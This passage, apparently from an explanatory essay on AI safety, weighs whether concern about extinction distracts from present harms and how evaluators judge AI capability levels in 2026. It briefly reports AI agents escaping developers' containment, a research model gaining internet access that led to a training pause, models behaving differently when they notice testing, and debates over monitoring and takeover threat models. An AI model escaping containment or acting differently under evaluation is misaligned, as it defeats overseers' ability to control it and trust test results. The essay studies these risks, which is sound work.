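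This defence works only if most of the strong systems stay well-behaved. If many of them came from the same model, or learned from one another's work, a single fault could affect them all, just as one flood can stop both of a power plant's cooling pumps. Such a common cause would make the failure more severe, because the systems meant to contain it would fail too.

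## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Even if weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons, the people who study them may compete for money, researchers' time and space in legislation. Some critics of the catastrophe definition say it diverts these resources from harms AI already causes. Some people who work on catastrophe worry instead that a broad definition would fill the field with everyday problems and leave too few resources for preventing extinction.

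### The argument from limited resources

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders can support only some of the work. If society makes extinction one of its highest priorities, they argue, it will have fewer resources for protecting workers and privacy or correcting biased decisions.

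Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop. They compare it to defence against asteroids, which gets a little money because a strike is possible but unlikely. They also concede that talk of a rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general.

A limited budget means that concern about extinction could divert money from present harms, but it doesn't show that it does, because the total spent on AI's dangers could grow. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

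*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Even if investment in AI rose at about the time people began to discuss extinction, a critic would have to show that the discussion caused the investment and that the investment took attention away from present harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the discussion.

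The opposite worry, that discussing present harms draws attention from extinction, is partly about explaining the risk clearly. In *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety*, a forum commenter describes asking people to imagine an AI that can outmanoeuvre its adversaries, but they go back to picturing a better chatbot. The commenter finds mentioning present harms that have no link to alignment "more of a distraction than a help". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a more political fear, that everyday concerns could push extinction out of legislation altogether.

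Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose ranking projects on merit, which would answer both complaints if people ranked well. Finding out whether either kind of diversion is happening requires evidence, and the answer could differ between the public, funders and legislators.

### What people think after reading about extinction

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

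One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

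As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern about extinction distracted people from present harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
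| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the claim, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and none of the third study's changes in the table came close.

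In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than widespread misinformation. The ratings are probably only a rough guide to how bad people think each outcome would be.

Ratings also don't make people trade one risk off against another. Someone who gives bias 8 out of 10 can raise extinction from 5 to 6 without lowering bias, but a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. The control group had already been exposed to the headlines of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing five more.

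Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes more accurately that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

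Studies of what moves people to act also make it hard to believe that concern about extinction is drawing many people away from other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues campaign to get the public to demand stronger AI policy, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but no obvious stake in extinction messages doing badly.

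*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a British trial that found much the same. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14.

It is less clear whether fear of losing control is growing or shrinking. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern is steady at about 60% across several polls, including one by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. But the forum post reports that Seismic's survey found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

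The evidence on public opinion is therefore against the claim that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. The reverse claim has been tested less. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports statistical tests of the effects of existential headlines, but none of whether reading about bias or job losses makes people worry less about extinction.

### What worries AI researchers

Researchers might be easier to distract than the public, since they read more about AI and can change what they work on. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of them run from University College London in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 who started the survey, of whom 5,318 finished. After removing people who hadn't given consent,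 the team analysed 4,260 responses.

The survey had one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving some two or three labels.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
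| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% named existential risk, despite its prominence in the media and in policy. That figure depends on how they categorised the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about alignment or control. The last four rows of the table add up to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, which still leaves nearly nine in ten answers about something else.

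The wording of the question also matters, because someone asked for a single worry might name misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think researchers have no special ability to predict such things. The answers are useful because they show what is most on people's minds, but they don't show how dangerous anything is. Only 4.5% named bias, for example, but few people would conclude that biased lending deserves little attention.

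Answers also varied with whether researchers thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. So researchers may disagree about which risks matter because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

The survey makes it unlikely that concern about extinction had come to dominate researchers' thinking by mid-2024, a year after the Center for AI Safety's statement. It can't show whether concern about present harms had fallen, because it was conducted only once. Its response rate was also low, and people who answer long surveys about AI's effects may be unusually interested in them. The survey also came two years before agents escaped from their developers' containment.

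### Money and staff

Diversion from present harms is most plausible in funding, because a grant spent on one concern can't be spent on another. There seem to be no good figures for 2025 or 2026 that break down spending on AI's risks by type of concern. The available figures cover single funders and measure different things.

The largest funder of AI safety is the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, its fund for advanced AI lists 184 grants in 2025 and 46 in 2026. The bulletin estimates that about 70 of the organisation's roughly 180 staff work on AI safety. One grant can be a hundred times the size of another, so the number of grants is a poor measure of how much money was given.

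Work on present harms has large donors of its own. Klein (2026) reports in *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)* that ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with $500 million to spend over five years. Its first twelve grants went to organisations that monitor AI or try to hold its makers accountable. None went to an academic centre for AI safety or alignment, according to Granted, the grant-listing company that published Klein's ranking.

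These figures can't show whether money was diverted, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. If a foundation gives $10 million to research on controlling superintelligence, work on bias loses $10 million if the foundation would otherwise have paid for audits of lending programs, but nothing if it would have bought malaria nets. The second case is realistic, because AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes that the former Open Philanthropy supports. Likewise, the foundations behind Humanity AI might never have paid for alignment research.

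Publication counts are ambiguous in the same way. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in Silva's count, but that could be because researchers switched subjects or because new people entered the field.

The UK's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work but kept loss of control. Its shift towards national security explains this better than fear of extinction does. Both versions of the claim remain plausible but unproven for research funding.

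### What legislators have done

Some legislators have taken the distraction claim seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a warning from the UK House of Lords that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

Figures on how legislators divide their time between these concerns are also missing, so the best evidence is the laws they have passed. California has a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, and another on companion chatbots, SB 243. Britain extended its Online Safety Act to AI chatbots after people used the Grok model to make sexual deepfakes, while a separate AI bill stalled, as the forum post on extinction messaging recounts. The main frontier AI bills in the US Congress haven't passed either. These are only examples, but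 they don't suggest that work on extinction laws is delaying laws on present harms.

The European Union is a harder case, because lawmakers there have delayed and slimmed down important parts of the AI Act. According to the forum post, this is the result of well-organised industry lobbying, which has also worked against rules on frontier AI elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds some truth in the related complaint that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves. They could do this without mentioning extinction.

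Richards and colleagues raise a conflict between the two concerns over what a law should contain, which more legislative time wouldn't resolve. A law that stopped developers from releasing their models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and leave the market to a few large companies.

### Who campaigns together

Campaigners have begun to combine their causes. In March 2026 the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups backed a declaration of 34 principles (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). Its themes include keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. Someone could support these aims out of fear of either superintelligence or a careless employer. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner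 worked together on a bill to track job losses from AI.

Groups that warn of extinction have also sought help from outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make had 1.6 million views.

A lasting coalition is less certain. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* lists experts who fear extinction, child-safety advocates, unions and opponents of local data centres, and doubts that they can unite, because they don't always agree about what the threat is. Many opponents of data centres are angry about water and electricity bills but don't object to AI in general. The commenter who found present harms distracting would welcome a big coalition if there were already feasible policies that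 only needed more support, but thinks the policies that would help most are rather radical.

Transformer argues that everyday concerns may get extinction onto the agenda. The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, public anger that was at first about harmful Instagram posts led to a law that imposes much wider duties on online platforms, and ministers have kept extending those duties.

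That law did grow, but mostly to cover other harms from online content and services. Moving from there to rules for containing AI agents would be a bigger step. California's two laws show that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm, which is some evidence against the fear that attention to one will push out the other. Still, a coalition could win age limits for chatbots and better statistics on job losses without getting any rule that makes a superintelligence easier to stop.

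## Can anyone tell which capability level has been reached?

A rule that applies only to very capable systems is useless unless somebody can tell which systems those are, and the tiered definition of AI safety has the same weakness. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that tiers require measurements precise enough to sort systems into them. They recommend checking a system's tier repeatedly, from before its training to after its release.

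### How evaluators try to place a system

Evaluators can give a system tasks, compare its work with that of experts, or measure how much it helps the people who use it. The evaluator METR combines the first two in a measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a horizon of one hour grows to eight hours within a year.

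A system that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for a hospital or a power grid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take many more tasks. A system that fails 3% of the time has a nearly 5% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰), so even a perfect score on 100 tasks wouldn't establish 99% reliability. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

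A trial with users can show what a model adds to a person's work. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot doesn't show how either model compares with an expert working alone, so it can't establish which tier Fable 5 belongs in.

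Tests before a release also have to be quick. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. METR aimed to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, not whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its policies.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

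A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or more time, so capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo and colleagues note. The tests can also miss dangers when a model's abilities are uneven. Models may also behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats Anthropic's original safety levels as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe the risk of catastrophe directly, so the company must infer it from test results, as a bank infers from old records whether someone will repay a loan. The inference can be wrong, and two evaluators may reach different answers. Kasirzadeh worries most that a developer will assign a dangerous model too low a level and release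 it with weak safeguards. One suggested remedy is a larger safety margin, so that a model moves up a level before tests show that it must. Another is to make developers financially responsible for the accuracy of their classifications.

Kasirzadeh also warned that several models might be dangerous together even if each was below the threshold. This problem has become more pressing. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. (A mathematician disputes how much credit belongs to OpenAI.) Testing one agent alone would reveal little about what thousands can do.

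### What systems could do in late 2026

By then AI had produced mathematics that no person had managed. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had published in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). AI agents also finished many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In both fields a computer can check many of the answers, which makes it easier to train models to do well.

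Research also requires deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as training language models and making them resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI wrote the code, so coding skill had little effect on the comparison.

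Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same AI coder. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied enormously between problems. Suppose a model needed only a tenth of the expert's computing on half the problems, but nearly twice as much on the other half. Its score would be 10 on the first half and about 0.53 on the second, and the geometric average that Jaffe and Sherburn use would come to

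√(10 × 0.53) ≈ 2.3.

A model can therefore beat the experts on average and still be worse than them at half the work.

The speed of progress also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months, a rate that would make it 16 times as high after a year. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months, or risen about 1.8-fold in a year. Someone who planned safeguards around the first figure would try to have them ready much sooner than someone who used the second.

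Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a new component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the problems may not have required invention, and the result isn't clear evidence of a limit on the models.

There are better reasons to doubt that the models have overtaken human researchers. The problems were much easier to check than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four is too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

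The study may also understate what models can do for other reasons. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a developer could afford to give the model far more help. An older model, Opus 5.0, did better the more its testers let it think.

TasteVal gives everyone a problem to solve, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. Anthropic tested something closer to this in August 2026 with a separate benchmark called TASTE. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time.

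METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is the length of the tasks. To time an expert on a month-long task, an evaluator has to pay for a month of work, and by then there may be a newer model to test.

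### Which of the three levels fits?

| Ability | Evidence from 2026 | Level it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Some research mathematics | Disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years | Above human |
| Persuasion by text | Shifted opinions more than elite debaters did | Above human |
| Choosing experiments for a set problem | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, on average | Roughly human or above |
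| Software | Often finishes tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Roughly human |
| Judging research proposals | 60% agreement, against 77% for people | Below human |
| Designing useful tests of AI | No useful designs | Below human |

No single capability level fits current AI systems. They can settle some questions that mathematicians couldn't, so "below human level" is a strange description, but they still have trouble judging a research proposal, so they aren't superintelligent either.

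Whether a model is "roughly human" overall depends on how someone counts abilities. A model might be superhuman at half the items on a list of five branches of mathematics and five kinds of judgement. If the list treated mathematics as one ability, the same model would be superhuman at one item in six. Morris and colleagues have the same problem because they ask whether a system performs at a given level on "most" cognitive tasks.

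Many safety decisions don't depend on a system's overall capability level. OpenAI could place its Astra model at its Critical level for cyberattacks without deciding whether Astra was an AGI. Tiers for separate abilities can therefore still be used even if nobody agrees on a system's general level.

Capability tests are less useful for a danger that needs several abilities at once. A system that tried to take control from people might need to be good at hacking, persuasion, planning and judgement, and nobody knows how good. Its weakest ability might hold it back for years, and then a modest improvement in that ability could make it much more dangerous. An evaluator who tracked only the system's strengths would miss the change.

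### Recognising a threshold from the inside

Even a threshold for a single ability can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. The company's access to the evidence was about as good as possible, since most of it came from its own research.

METR also got unusual access, including internal test results and interviews with staff. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range, Anthropic would be well short of its threshold. Readers can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence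 METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

The people involved also differed on when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July, in which case its acknowledgement on 10 November came about four months late.

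Outsiders would have found it even harder. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but had not otherwise sped up. The acceleration was clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models were included.

Knowing how fast AI is progressing doesn't reveal how much of the research AI is doing. Cotra tries to work backwards from one to the other. More computing power also improves AI, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold increase in the rate at which researchers find better methods. Researchers need both labour and computing power to find those methods. If the two matter equally, then

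rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With the same computing power, discovering methods at two to three times the rate would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the guess to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits surprisingly well. But such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

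### A verdict that expires

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

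Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples withheld from the public version, and thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in these than in the public evidence. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing.

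METR had reasoned in a similar way in May. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but it accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because other evidence showed the model wasn't capable enough.

In safety-case terms, both verdicts rely on the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. That argument weakens as models become more capable. The October review covered models from July, and Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by the time METR published it. Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage, its developer has to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found less convincing.

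OpenAI had to act that autumn before anyone had settled such questions. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody has to notice the problem before giving the order.

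OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release, and it has introduced safety cases. Reviews at fixed stages are a sensible response to uncertain measurements, because they happen whether or not anyone thinks the model has reached a new level. But safety cases still depend on those measurements. If OpenAI argues that a model can't do something dangerous, it has to repeat the tests whenever the model improves or gets a new tool.

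### Different plans from the same evidence

People who agree about what AI can do now may still prepare for different capability levels. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

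Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil forecast slower progress in a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The mathematical results were public, so the gap probably has more to do with what people expect to follow from them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that automation is near, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence, because researchers could still run short of computing power for their experiments.

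Small changes in assumptions can also change a forecast substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since progress on eight tidy problems may not match progress inside a leading laboratory.

A government that accepted Patel's forecast would want ways to control superintelligence within a few years. One that accepted Erdil's could reasonably spend more of that time on agents, job losses and unfair lending. But it would still need to start preparing for superintelligence now, even if that was more likely to come much later, because Erdil's forecast includes a one in five chance of AI that outperforms every human expert in little more than two years.
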